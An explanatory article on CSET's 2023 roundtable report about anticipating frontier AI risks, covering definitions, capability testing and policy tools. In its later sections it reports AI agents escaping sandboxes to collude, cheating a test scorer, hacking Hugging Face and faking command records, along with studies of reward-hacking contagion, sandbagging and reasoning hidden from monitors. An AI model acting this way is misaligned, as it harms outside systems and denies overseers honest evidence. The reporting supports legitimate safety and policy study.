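# "Skating to Where the Puck Is Going": The 2023 CSET Report on Anticipating Frontier AI Risks

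## The 2023 roundtable and its argument for acting before proof

*Skating to Where the Puck Is Going*, by Toner, Ji and colleagues (2023), is a 23-page report on how governments and companies could prepare for risks from the most advanced AI systems. It summarises a virtual roundtable held in July 2023 by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Toner and colleagues argued, contentiously, that policymakers should prepare for dangerous capabilities that nobody had yet shown an AI system to have.

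CSET (2023) listed the report as new in its newsletter of 26 October 2023. The newsletter was monthly then, so CSET probably published the report in October or the last days of September. American AI policy was unsettled at the time. In the same issue, CSET reported that the White House planned an executive order on AI within days, and that senators were split over whether developers of powerful models should need a licence or could certify their own safety.

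The title borrows advice from ice hockey to skate to where the puck is going, not to where it has been. CSET's executive summary credits the line to Wayne Gretzky. Barry Popik, who traces the origins of phrases, found that Gretzky's father Walter said in January 1982 that he had given his son this advice. Maclean's complained about its overuse in business in *Why businesspeople won't stop using that Gretzky quote*. In the report, the puck stands for AI capability. Participants thought that most debates about AI's future "are anchored in current technologies" such as chatbots, according to a passage that Google DeepMind's *Pathways & Ideas* reprints. Popik's page also records the objection that at least one player should always go after the puck itself, which in policy would mean somebody still dealing with the harm AI does now.

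### The meeting and the people in it

Google DeepMind ran nine such events with outside organisations during 2023. Its *The Changing Landscape of AI* introduces the summary of the series. The company said it held them because a developer at the leading edge has a responsibility to demystify AI and to hear a broad range of voices. The partners it lists include the British Science Association on AI in science, Chatham House on data and the Royal Society of Arts on education. CSET's session covered the research frontier and what it means for national security.

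Google DeepMind and its partners sent participants reading in advance, and Google DeepMind acknowledges in *What We Learned* that this reading influenced how people framed the conversations. In some sessions, participants also found it easier to agree about existing problems than about possible futures, which were the subject of the meeting. According to Google DeepMind's *Opportunities & Risks*, the technical forecast at the CSET session came from Matthew Botvinick of Google DeepMind, one of the hosts. He presented the material behind the five augmentations, the ways developers were extending existing models.

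PNNL's *Exploring Risks at the AI Research Frontier* (2023) names ten participants. They are the same ten people who signed the report as authors.

| Organisation | Participants | Kind of organisation |
|---|---|---|
| CSET | Helen Toner, Jessica Ji, John Bansemer | Policy research centre and co-host |
| Google DeepMind | Lucy Lim, Matt Botvinick, Mikel Rodriguez | AI developer and co-host |
| Microsoft Security Research | Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, also of the CITRIS Policy Lab and the Goldman School of Public Policy at UC Berkeley | Research group in a technology company |
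| ARC Evals | Chris Painter | Tester of AI models for dangerous capabilities, later renamed METR |
| Centre for Long-Term Resilience | Jess Whittlestone | British think tank on extreme risks |
| Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) | Court Corley | US government research laboratory |

Four of the ten worked for Google DeepMind or Microsoft, and nobody came from a regulator. This matters for how much weight to put on the "broad consensus" that CSET reports in the executive summary, namely that more capable systems would probably arrive within a few years. It was the consensus of a small invited group. Some of its members knew from the inside what their employers were building, which makes them better forecasters than most. Their employers also had a stake in any rules that followed. Toner was alert to this second problem: an article with Timothy Fist, CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier*,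 warns of regulatory capture, in which powerful incumbents bend the rules in their own favour. (That article came out of a separate set of workshops, which CSET held with the Center for a New American Security the same summer.)

According to the executive summary, the report's themes do not necessarily reflect the views of CSET or Google DeepMind. CSET's *Summary of "Skating to Where the Puck is Going"*, a short sheet for policymakers, has the same disclaimer for the recommendations.

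### What "frontier AI" means

A general-purpose AI model, also called a foundation model, can do many jobs, whereas most AI systems do only one, such as recommending videos. Developers train such a model on a very broad range of data, and they or their customers can then adapt it to particular tasks. The best-known kind is the large language model, which learns by predicting the next fragment of text and can then translate, write software or solve mathematical problems. "Frontier AI" means the most advanced general-purpose models.

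Toner and colleagues had no precise definition of frontier AI and acknowledged that the field had none either. Google DeepMind reports that they used the term for models "comparable to or slightly beyond the current cutting edge". Under this definition, a model that leads the field today stops counting as frontier AI once its successors have clearly passed it, regardless of its capabilities. The UK government's October 2023 discussion paper, *Frontier AI capabilities and risks*, similarly defines it as models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day.

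*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) defines frontier AI differently, as any highly capable foundation model that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. It gives examples such as enabling a non-expert to make a biological or chemical weapon, and escaping human control through deception. The definition excludes narrow systems, even dangerous ones. For example, it leaves out a program built only to find toxic molecules, because Anderljung and colleagues think more targeted rules suit such a program better.

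The two definitions classify older models differently. Suppose a model can help an amateur make a weapon, and two years later ten better models exist. The older model is no longer frontier AI under the moving definition, but it still is under the risk-based one, and it may be more worrying than before if copies have spread. The moving definition is much easier to apply because it needs only a ranking of models, but a high rank is not in itself a reason to regulate a model. The risk-based definition is based on danger, which is a reason to regulate, but nobody could judge that danger reliably in 2023.

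Anderljung and colleagues saw this difficulty and suggested that regulators begin with models that advance the state of the art, identified by the amount of computing power used to train them. In practice, then, the two definitions cover much the same models at first and diverge as people learn which capabilities are dangerous and which training runs produce them. Anderljung and colleagues also conceded that their wording was too imprecise for a legal text, but the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025) still adopts it.

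The risk-based definition in *Frontier AI Regulation* fits the roundtable's argument for acting before proof. Anderljung and colleagues stress that it covers models that *could* have dangerous capabilities, because many of the precautions they propose come before anyone knows whether a model has them. In their view, the models then on the market did not yet appear to have capabilities that dangerous, so a definition restricted to proven danger would have covered none of them. The two documents are not independent, though, since Whittlestone was one of the lead authors of *Frontier AI Regulation* and its acknowledgements thank Toner and Lim for feedback.

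### The argument and its missing premise

The central argument takes up two sentences of the report, which Google DeepMind quotes in its summary of the series. Together with the claims about progress in the executive summary, it runs as follows:

1. AI capabilities are advancing fast, and considerably more capable systems are likely within a few years.
2. Some of the capabilities that may plausibly emerge could cause severe harm.
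3. The evidence for those capabilities is still speculative, because researchers have seen them only "in primitive forms".
4. Waiting for definitive proof would therefore be irresponsible, given how severe the harm could be.

The participants based the first premise on work already under way. The summary sheet describes "foreseeable extensions" of existing language models, such as connecting them to tools. This is a fairly modest forecast, since it relies more on the direction of current work than on guesses about new inventions. One of those extensions reached consumers after the meeting but before the report appeared in the newsletter, where CSET noted that paying ChatGPT users could now speak to it and show it images.

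The second and third premises are in slight tension. In the executive summary the risks of the new systems are "evident", while in the body of the report the concerns are speculative "by necessity". Both can be true if some chance of serious harm is evident but the arrival of the particular capabilities is speculative. Still, someone who read only the summary would come away with a firmer claim than the one Toner and colleagues defend. The third premise is also dated, because concerns about cyberattacks, at least, are no longer speculative. CSET's page on *Helen Toner*, who now directs the centre, lists a 2026 Fortune op-ed about an AI-driven cyberattack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

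The conclusion is narrower than it may look. It rules out only the extreme policy of requiring definitive proof before acting, which hardly any field of public safety does. It leaves open how much evidence is enough, and for which measures.

The conclusion also does not follow from the first three premises alone. Severe harm and weak evidence give no reason to hurry if the same precautions would work equally well next year, when better information would be available. The argument needs the further premise that early measures work better than late ones, which those two sentences leave unstated.

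The best support for acting before proof comes from Anderljung and colleagues, who describe three difficulties with governing frontier models. Dangerous capabilities can arise unexpectedly, so there may be little or no warning. Once a model is in wide use, its developer cannot reliably prevent misuse. Models can also spread quickly, for instance when a developer releases one openly, and safeguards are then easy to get around. Each difficulty makes a measure less effective if it comes late. Governments are also slow to build expertise and write standards. But people who wait learn what the danger looks like and can target their measures better, as critics of early action stress. Whether this benefit outweighs the harm of delay probably varies from one danger to another.

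### When a capability appears and when it does harm

How much is lost by waiting depends on the distinction between the date a dangerous capability first emerges and the date it causes significant harm. This distinction comes from Google DeepMind's summary of the whole series, written by Eimear Nolan and Rachel Foley of the company's policy staff. They put it in their own words and do not credit it to the CSET report. They say policy responses will depend more on the second date than on the first. Google DeepMind acknowledges that Lim, who took part in the CSET roundtable, gave them editorial support.

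Nolan and Foley quote two examples from the CSET report that show why a capability and the harm it enables can arrive far apart or close together. In the first, a model might produce instructions for a chemical weapon while the state strictly controls the ingredients, so the capability has arrived but the harm has not, and may never come. In the second, a model can't take in enough text at once to run a mass campaign of spear-phishing (fraudulent messages tailored to each victim). The model looks harmless, but giving it software tools and a way to save files for later removes the obstacle without any change to the model itself.

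Toner and colleagues argue against waiting for proof that a capability exists, which would come at the first date. A government that waited for this proof could still act between the two dates. That interval could be ample in the chemical case, because controls on ingredients are already in place, but it could be only days in the spear-phishing case. The roundtable's argument is strong when the interval is short compared with the time a government needs to respond, and much weaker when it is long.

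### A worked example with invented figures

Simple arithmetic shows how much the missing premise matters. The following reconstruction of the argument uses invented figures, and none of it comes from Toner and colleagues.

Suppose a harm would cost $500 billion. Early action would cut the damage by 30%, and late action by 10%. The government can choose only one of these policies. Either costs $0.5 billion, but the government pays for late action only if the danger appears, which has probability p.

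With early action the government pays $0.5 billion for certain, and with probability p society also suffers the remaining $350 billion of damage. The expected cost, in billions, is 0.5 + 350p. With late action nobody pays anything unless the danger appears, and then the bill is $0.5 billion plus $450 billion of damage, which gives an expected cost of 450.5p. Early action is cheaper when

0.5 + 350p < 450.5p, which means p > 0.5 / 100.5, or about 0.5%.

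At a probability of 1%, for instance, early action has an expected cost of $4.0 billion and late action one of about $4.5 billion.

If each policy instead costs $10 billion and nothing else changes, the threshold becomes 10 / 110, or about 9%. At a probability of 1%, early action is now the worse choice, with an expected cost of $13.5 billion against $4.6 billion for late action. In general, early action is better when the probability p is greater than c / (c + D), where c is the cost of either policy and D is the extra damage that early action prevents compared with late action.

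The missing premise enters at D. The table gives the probability above which early action is the better choice, under three assumptions about how well early action works.

| Cost of either policy | Early cuts 30%, late 10% | Early cuts 12%, late 10% | Both cut 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.5 billion | 0.5% | 4.8% | Never wins |
| $10 billion | 9% | 50% | Never wins |

In the last column, early action has no advantage, and waiting is the better policy at any probability short of certainty. The harm is still $500 billion, so severity alone does not justify acting early. The example also favors waiting by assuming that somebody notices the danger in time for late action to help. If nobody does, and the full $500 billion of damage follows, the thresholds in the first column fall to about 0.3% and 7%.

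The hardest number to estimate is p, because capabilities that exist only in primitive forms have no track record. This matters less for a measure that imposes little burden. If the threshold for acting is half a percent, a government that is confident p exceeds it does not have to know whether p is 2% or 20%. For a more burdensome measure, the threshold falls within that range, so the decision depends on a number nobody has. Requiring developers to report test results would probably impose little burden. Licensing, which Anderljung and colleagues list as an option while warning against overregulation, could impose far more if it delayed useful products, so adopting it early would require correspondingly better evidence.

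## The capabilities the report expected, and what testing can reveal

A plain language model takes in text and returns text. It can't open a website or run a program, and it keeps nothing from one conversation to the next. Each of the five augmentations loosens a limit like these. Toner and colleagues thought the augmentations could greatly widen the range of harm a model might do.

### Multimodality, tools, planning and memory

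A multimodal system can receive or produce several kinds of material, such as text, images, audio and video. PNNL, whose chief AI scientist took part in the roundtable, warned that such systems could spread misinformation and would be more open to attack. Each new kind of input gives an attacker another place to hide instructions for the model. Multimodality was hardly a prediction by the time the report came out, because the UK government's discussion paper of October 2023 already described frontier models as increasingly multimodal. It also seems to have played little part in the two cases from 2026 described below, where the AI systems worked in text and code.

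Tool use means connecting a model to outside software that it can operate fairly independently. A model given control of a web browser, for example, can take actions on websites instead of only retrieving and writing text. Some participants considered tool use the most worrying augmentation in the near term. The reasons Google DeepMind quotes are the range of actions that tools make possible, the high stakes of some of them, and the difficulty of predicting the results. With tools, a model can cause harm without a person having to act on its bad advice.

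Tool use developed quickly. In October 2024, CSET's *Through the Chat Window and Into the Real World* described early AI agents, systems that pursue a goal through a series of actions with little human direction. These early products were already on the market and could write code or order food. CSET warned that agents could cause more serious accidents than chatbots and make it harder to say who was responsible. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skill broke into the real systems of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes.

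Deeper reasoning and planning let a model break a goal into steps, detect when a step has failed and try another. A UK government foresight paper from October 2023 described these skills, together with better memory, as what agents lacked to do more than basic tasks without oversight. The agents in the Hugging Face incident evidently had them. Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, one of the three investigators, reports in a summary under the same title (Greenblatt, 2026) that the agents found a general way to cheat on their test within four hours. They then spent days on joint projects to make the cheating look legitimate.

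Memory lets a model work on jobs too long for a single exchange, but it can also preserve bad habits. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) measured this with programming problems that included a faulty automatic test, which correct code failed and only a cheat forbidden by the instructions could pass. Some agents saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, then got a new problem in the same conversation, with no teammate's work on it to see. Of these agents, 70% cheated on the new problem, compared with 32% of agents that had seen no teammate's work on the first. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes from the first one, the figure was 39%, so the notes passed on much less of the habit than the full conversation did.

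### Interaction between AI systems

CSET's executive summary describes the fifth augmentation as increased interaction "between AI systems", while Google DeepMind describes it as increased interaction between "these systems and users". The difference matters because more interaction with users raises questions about persuasion and dependence, whereas AI systems that interact with each other can coordinate without anyone noticing. The main evidence from 2026 concerns interaction between AI systems.

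OpenAI had put each agent in the hacking test into its own sandbox, a computing environment meant to be sealed off from the others. Between 7 and 13 July 2026, according to Greenblatt, about 1,200 of them communicated through an unauthorised message board and used it to help each other cheat. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this exchange. One agent found a way in, hundreds were using it within hours, and about 700 eventually joined the attack. In their written reasoning, they most often said they wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it or tamper with it. Others were looking for solutions to particular tasks. An internal OpenAI model accounted for most of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol for roughly 5%.

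The evidence suggests that the agents broke into Hugging Face to get a better score, not to cause damage. This makes the incident more worrying in one respect, because many ordinary tasks also have a score or check attached. But the investigators had only about 1,300 transcripts, supplied by OpenAI and nearly all from a single week. Under their agreement with the company, they did not assess the effectiveness of its safeguards or the extent of the damage. OpenAI has since said that agents used unauthorised message boards in training as early as May, and that a compromise of its own infrastructure continued after 13 July. The investigators did not check either account.

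Unlike an incident, an experiment can show what would have happened if the agents had been unable to see each other's work. Vaid ran 17 experiments, with hypotheses and methods registered in advance and 20,111 agents built on six frontier models. Agents using one OpenAI model cheated 7% of the time when working alone. In teams with a shared record of everyone's submissions, 94% of those that saw an accepted cheating submission went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

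For the largest experiment, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent worked on a problem for five rounds and could see the latest code of six neighbours. Vaid planted one cheater in each network and 64 agents that always submitted honest code. In the first round after the cheat appeared, 11% of agents cheated, and three rounds later 30% did. The rate was 44% among agents with at least one cheating neighbour and 2% among the rest. When the honest agents posted warnings that the test was faulty, cheating reached only 12% after three rounds. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

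The contrast between 44% and 2% doesn't by itself prove contagion, since agents weren't given cheating neighbours purely at random. Vaid's stronger evidence comes from experiments in which agents saw an identical cheat and only its label changed. When the record showed that auditors had later overturned the approval, the share of agents that copied the cheat fell from 96% to 68%. Approval therefore affects copying, but most agents still copied a cheat that was recorded as caught. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that saw them also cheated. A company that relies on rejecting bad work would have missed about a third of the problem. Vaid concedes that every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, and that the first cheat was planted in most of the experiments. How often a first cheat arises in ordinary use is unknown.

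The cases suggest that the augmentations matter most in combination. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026*, an overview from November 2026, describes models, agents, tools and their operating environments as combining into more capable systems. The agents that attacked Hugging Face needed tools to act, planning to persist, and a shared written record to build on each other's work.

### How much of this was a forecast

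The list Botvinick presented came from his employer, Google DeepMind, which writes that "we proposed" the five augmentations at the roundtable. CSET introduces them as ways in which existing systems "are currently being augmented". On the whole, the list is better read as a developer's account of work under way than as a prediction, so it would not show much foresight if the company went on to build what it listed.

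Parts of the report did look further ahead. In its passage on tool use, it predicted that frontier systems would "soon" act on the open internet and on users' own data and applications, and the first such products were on sale about a year later. It also predicted that tools would bring unpredictable, high-stakes results. The Hugging Face incident bears this out, though one incident at one company is little evidence of how common such results are.

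An insider's list of projects in progress is still useful. Participants complained that debates about AI lacked, in words Google DeepMind reprints, "a clear sense of which tools or capabilities might bridge the gap" between present and future. Such a list provides that better than speculation would. But outsiders cannot tell what a developer has left off, whether because it was secret or because nobody at the company was working on it.

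The boundary between a model and the software around it has also shifted. CSET's *AI System-to-Model Innovation* describes how lessons from systems built around a model inform the design of later models. A skill that engineers first supply through external software can then become part of the model itself. Testing this year's bare model may therefore reveal little about what the same model can do with next year's software, or about what its successor can do.

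### The six dangerous capabilities

Companies had begun to test their most advanced models for dangerous capabilities before the roundtable met. CSET's executive summary names six kinds.

| Capability | What testers look for |
|---|---|
| Autonomous replication | Whether a model can acquire resources, copy itself and adapt to new challenges |
| Dangerous knowledge | Information about sensitive subjects, such as making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons |
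| Offensive cyber operations | The capacity to attack computer systems |
| Manipulation | The ability to persuade, manipulate or deceive human observers |
| Advanced cognition | Long-term planning and correction of its own errors |
| Situational awareness | Understanding of its own development, testing and deployment |

Weapons knowledge, hacking and manipulation can each hurt people fairly directly. Planning and error correction, however, are also skills that customers pay for, and no developer will try to build a model without them. "Deeper reasoning and planning" is also one of the five augmentations. A test of planning should therefore measure how far the skill extends and what else the model can do with it, rather than pass only models that lack it. Situational awareness complicates testing in another way, because a model with enough of it may behave differently during the test.

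### From a suspected danger to a decision

An evaluation has to turn a worry into something a tester can count. For autonomous replication, the process runs roughly as follows.

1. Testers define the danger precisely enough to recognise it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) takes it to be a system's ability to create copies of itself that can spread across the internet.
2. They divide it into tasks, since nobody wants to release a model onto the internet and see whether it spreads. UK AISI's *RepliBench* contains 20 evaluations made up of 65 tasks.
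3. They run the model on the tasks, usually with tools, and score each attempt against criteria fixed beforehand.
4. They compare the scores with a capability threshold, a level of ability at which the developer has said that severe harm becomes possible.
5. If the model is near the threshold, the developer strengthens its safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds two kinds in company policies: measures to stop thieves from stealing the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and measures to prevent misuse of the model once it is in service.

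Each step involves a judgement that can go wrong. A model might complete most of the tasks and still fail to replicate, because replication requires all of them in sequence, with nobody resetting the computer after a mistake. It might also fail one task for a trivial reason that a small software change would remove. CSET's *Response to NIST RFI*, written in 2024 for the US standards agency, compares a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) to a class exam and warns that people easily read too much into a model's success at one task. CSET also observes that the existing chemistry and biology benchmarks suit chatbots, while specialised models in those fields need other tests.

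The report's two examples show the two ways a decision can be mistaken. The model that writes chemical-weapon instructions fails its safety test, but the failure is a false alarm as long as the controls on ingredients hold. The same reasoning applies in biology. CSET's *Anticipating Biological Risk* proposes safeguards at several steps along the path to harm and marks where planning turns into physical work. The phishing example is a false all-clear, because the model passes the test before anyone gives it tools and memory. A false all-clear is probably worse than a false alarm, which loses the developer time or sales, because it removes the reason to keep looking for risks.

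### Why a clean result proves little

CSET's executive summary calls capability evaluations "a productive first step" that can at best give early warning of some risks. Google DeepMind says participants in its roundtables also warned against relying on them too heavily. Testers usually design each evaluation around one risk, so they may miss a worrying ability outside its scope. Toner and colleagues, quoted by Google DeepMind, add that many more risks will come from how models interact with their surroundings than from anything visible in the models themselves.

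Tests are also better at showing that a model can do something than at showing that it cannot. Centre for Future Generations' *AI governance challenges part 1* gives the example of testing whether a model lies in a hundred situations. One lie is strong evidence that the model can lie, but if it never lies, the tests show only that it did not lie in those situations.

A model that lies in one of every thousand situations has about a 90% chance of passing a hundred tests for lying (0.999^100 ≈ 0.90). In a service that handles a million conversations a day, the same model would lie about a thousand times daily. At the usual 95% confidence level, passing all hundred tests rules out only lying rates above roughly 3%. Running more tests would lower that figure, but the calculation assumes that the test situations are a fair sample of real use, and adding more tests of the same kind would not make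 the sample more representative.

Vaid's experiments show how badly the assumption can fail. One of the OpenAI models cheated 7% of the time when tested alone, but the same model cheated more than 90% of the time in a team where a cheat had been accepted. A developer that only tested the model alone would have missed this, and Vaid concludes that evaluations should let agents see each other's graded work. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, by contrast, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat, though this result is still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3.5%. The ranking of models may also depend on the setting. In an experiment by Hu and colleagues (2026), which Vaid cites, an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

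### What a model can do and what it will do

All six items on CSET's list describe abilities. Since then, researchers have paid more attention to propensity, a model's tendency to use an ability when nobody has asked it to. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) groups dangerous capability and propensity as one area of research, alongside measuring risk and forecasting downstream effects. The distinction matters for the evidence from 2026. OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack, and the surprise was that they would hack a real company to improve their scores.

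Propensity is harder to measure than ability, particularly when a model recognises that it is being tested. The model could then behave better than it otherwise would, or deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous skills. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes an early attempt to address this problem when evaluating GPT-5 before its release. METR had an AI system review the model's written reasoning for signs of deliberate underperformance, and judged such underperformance unlikely. The review also found many cases of cheating. OpenAI's answers to a checklist of questions made METR more confident that the results were not misleading.

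This method depends on the written reasoning accurately showing what the model is doing, and training can make it less accurate. Vaid describes an experiment in which Baker and colleagues (2025) rewarded a model for satisfying a monitor that read its reasoning. Under heavy training, the model kept cheating and wrote reasoning that hid its intention to cheat.

By July 2026, AI agents had been observed recognising tests. The agents in the Hugging Face incident knew they were being tested, read a research paper about the test, formed a mistaken belief about how its scorer treated cheats, and organised experiments to find out more. According to Greenblatt, more than 7% of the transcripts contained deliberately falsified records of what a command had done. These fakes were trial runs and easy to spot, and the investigators found no case in that week's transcripts where an agent had altered the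 original record. They also rarely found agents that seemed motivated to deceive people; most of the agents' effort went into fooling an automatic scorer. But developers use transcripts and scores to judge whether a model is safe, so an agent that falsifies them for a better grade makes the safety evidence less reliable, even if it isn't trying to deceive people.

Outsiders can learn little from even a sound test if the developer describes it badly. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, compared three developers' reports from spring 2025 with a proposed reporting standard to see which details of the chemical and biological tests were included and which were missing. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) still lists more basic problems as unsolved, including how to identify harms that have no precedent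 and how to anticipate early on the harms that appear only after other companies have built a model into their products. It adds that many safeguards lack a long record of use, so a developer who finds a dangerous capability in time may not know how well the prescribed remedy works.

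## Who should manage the risks, and with which policy tools

Companies that build frontier models usually also test them and decide how to respond to the results. According to CSET's executive summary, several roundtable participants thought this might leave industry with too much of the responsibility for managing risk. They wanted a better balance between companies and government. The main obstacle was the concentration of expertise in the private sector. CSET warns in its summary sheet that officials cannot oversee frontier AI properly while this continues. Google DeepMind reports that this view prevailed across its whole series of roundtables.

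### Government, developers and auditors

The report recommends that government employ enough technical staff to specify and run evaluations itself, that companies improve the science of testing and report their results, and that independent organisations add capacity by testing and auditing models. CSET also wants AI specialists to work with experts on particular dangers. For example, a test of a model's nuclear knowledge is of little use unless someone involved knows which facts are secret and which steps are hard, and many people with that knowledge work for governments.

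CSET says explicitly that third-party auditors do not remove the need for government expertise. One reason is that auditors depend on the company for access, as the investigators of the Hugging Face attack depended on OpenAI. An auditor also can't order a company to fix anything. And if the company picks and pays its auditor, a regulator needs its own experts to tell a thorough audit from a lenient one.

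The United States was still short of this expertise in 2026. Leiserson, quoted in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Two Sandbox Escapes, One Coalition, and 622 Patches*, says the government is "behind the curve", with few technically literate people in Congress and fewer in the administration after cuts. New York's AI oversight office got its first full-time employee in September 2026 (Spangler 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*), less than four months before the law it oversees was due to take effect. Britain is closer to the report's model because its AI Security Institute writes and runs its own tests.

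### Creating visibility

Toner and colleagues sort the policy tools into three groups: creating visibility, defining best practices, and incentivising or enforcing certain behaviour. To create visibility, they say governments should "encourage—or perhaps require" developers to tell an oversight body about the dangerous capabilities they find in tests and what they learn about real attempts at misuse. The government would learn what models can do before they cause harm, and a worrying result could trigger stricter safety measures. But a company that doesn't look for a capability has nothing to report, and an agency without experts may not understand what it receives.

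Toner and Fist described a more detailed version after their separate workshops in 2023. Developers would have to enter their models in a government registry before anyone could legally sell or use them, much as American corporations register with a state before doing business there. Each entry would cover computing power, training data, test results, and safety and security practices. The regulator would decide how much to publish, because full disclosure could expose trade secrets or help hackers. Toner and Fist also hoped running a registry would help the government build the capacity to do more.

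New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has some of these features. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). Developers of such models must publish transparency reports and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Those with yearly revenue above $500 million must also register and publish a safety framework. The state opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026.

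The act has some weaknesses as a source of visibility:

- New York exempts the incident reports from its public records law, so the state learns about incidents but the public may not.
- Toner and Fist warned that new methods could need less computing power, and that strict rules tied to a threshold would encourage developers to count creatively. A dangerous model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations is outside the act.
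- The largest fines are $1 million for a violation and $3 million for a repeat, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). For a company with $500 million in revenue, these are 0.2% and 0.6% of a year's income. They would matter even less to a larger one.

New York has since added enforcement staff. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) describes the dedicated AI unit that the state's attorney general announced on 17 November.

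Two other states have similar laws. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and Illinois's SB 315 starts in 2027. All three rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank that generally favours free markets. AEI considers compulsory transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can.

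### Defining best practices

Standard tests would let officials compare one company's model with another's, which is difficult while each developer designs its own tests. Government would help agree on the tests, and developers would run them at set points while building a model. But developers would have a reason to train their models to do well on a standard test, and the test may stay in the rules after researchers have found a better one.

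CSET held an earlier workshop with Stanford's Cyber Policy Center in July 2022. The resulting report, *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity*, recommends that policymakers go beyond writing standards and provide test beds or enable others to audit the security of models. Running tests would also give officials some of the experience they lack.

Companies have defined many of the best practices themselves. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, counts 12 major developers that have published safety frameworks. Such frameworks can be more technically informed than anything a legislature would write, but a company that sets its own capability thresholds can also raise them when they become inconvenient. The New York law makes this harder to do quietly because it requires large developers to publish their frameworks.

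The European Union has gone further than the American states. Its AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them and report serious incidents. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, offers one way to meet the act's requirements. Developers who do not sign the code must still comply with the act.

### Incentives and enforcement

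Procurement conditions let the government use its power as a customer. An agency could refuse to buy a model unless the developer had run certain tests and shared the results. This can work without a new law regulating the whole industry, and it gives officials information about products they are about to rely on. These conditions are weak when the agency needs the model more than the developer needs the contract. They also cover only what the government buys, so they may not apply to a model that a company uses internally.

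With certification, an approved body would check a frontier system against a standard, and buyers could then prefer certified products. Digital Watch's *Who Watches the Watchers* summarises a proposal from an organisation called Fathom, under which government would authorise private verifiers. If a verifier had approved a company, a court would presume that the company had taken proper care unless the other side showed otherwise. Insurance and a market advantage would give companies further reasons to take part. The main risk is that verifiers compete for customers by being lenient. A certificate can also go out of date quickly, since new tools and memory can change what a model can do.

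The report's third incentive is reduced liability for companies that disclose flaws and test results responsibly. A developer that fears a lawsuit has a reason not to record or report what it finds. Legal protection reduces that fear, but it can also weaken the incentive to prevent harm and leave victims without compensation. A sensible version would probably stop plaintiffs from using a disclosure made promptly against the company, but keep the company liable for the harm itself.

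Protecting companies would not help the outsiders who find many of the flaws. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper writes that many developers have no official channel for reporting jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to ignore its safety rules. Developers that do have one almost always demand a confidentiality agreement that can stop the finder from ever telling a government or another developer. Developers also grade the severity of the flaws themselves, by inconsistent standards. The most useful reform here may be to protect researchers who report to the authorities.

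### Which measures were ready for regulation

Toner and Fist thought that measures to improve visibility were "shovel-ready" in 2023. They thought most other measures were not, because the field lacked mature safety practices, agencies lacked staff who understood AI, and heavy burdens would push developers to build systems outside the rules. Of these other measures, protecting models from theft was the closest to ready, because existing software standards covered much of it. Requiring assessments before release was premature because there was no agreed set of tests. They proposed that developers first report the assessments they were already running, which regulators could turn into requirements over time.

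| Measure | Toner and Fist's view in 2023 | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Registration and reporting | Ready | New York requires large developers to register by January 2027; three states have reporting laws |
| Security against model theft | Nearly ready | Mostly a matter for company policies |
| Assessment before release | Premature to require | Compulsory in the EU for the most powerful models; voluntary under a US federal order |
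| Sharing of incidents | Worth investigating | Part of the state laws, as reports to government |

The American states legislated in roughly the order that Toner and Fist recommended, although this doesn't show that the article or the CSET report influenced them. The EU partly departed from that order by making evaluation compulsory before the science was settled. Toner and Fist were not wholly detached observers, since Toner was an unpaid member of the board of OpenAI's nonprofit at the time, and staff from Microsoft and OpenAI were technical contributors to the workshops.

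President Trump signed an executive order in early June 2026 that set up a voluntary review of the most advanced models for national security risks. The review can take up to a month before a model's release. The Next Web's *The AI models finding 10,000 vulnerabilities* reports that the administration weakened the scheme before Trump signed it.

### The comparison with software flaws

Participants looked to cybersecurity for a model of how companies might disclose dangerous capabilities. This is unsurprising, since three of them (Bansemer, Rodriguez and Siva Kumar) had also worked on CSET's 2022 workshop about AI and software flaws. According to PNNL, one idea was to adapt the US Vulnerabilities Equities Process, which PNNL says encourages companies to disclose flaws by freeing them from liability.

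*Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017) sets out how federal agencies decide what to do when the government learns of a flaw that is not yet public. The agencies weigh disclosing the flaw, so that somebody can fix it, against keeping it secret and using it, for example to spy on an adversary. The default is to disclose the flaw unless there is a demonstrable overriding interest in using it. The process governs the government's own conduct and does not address company liability.

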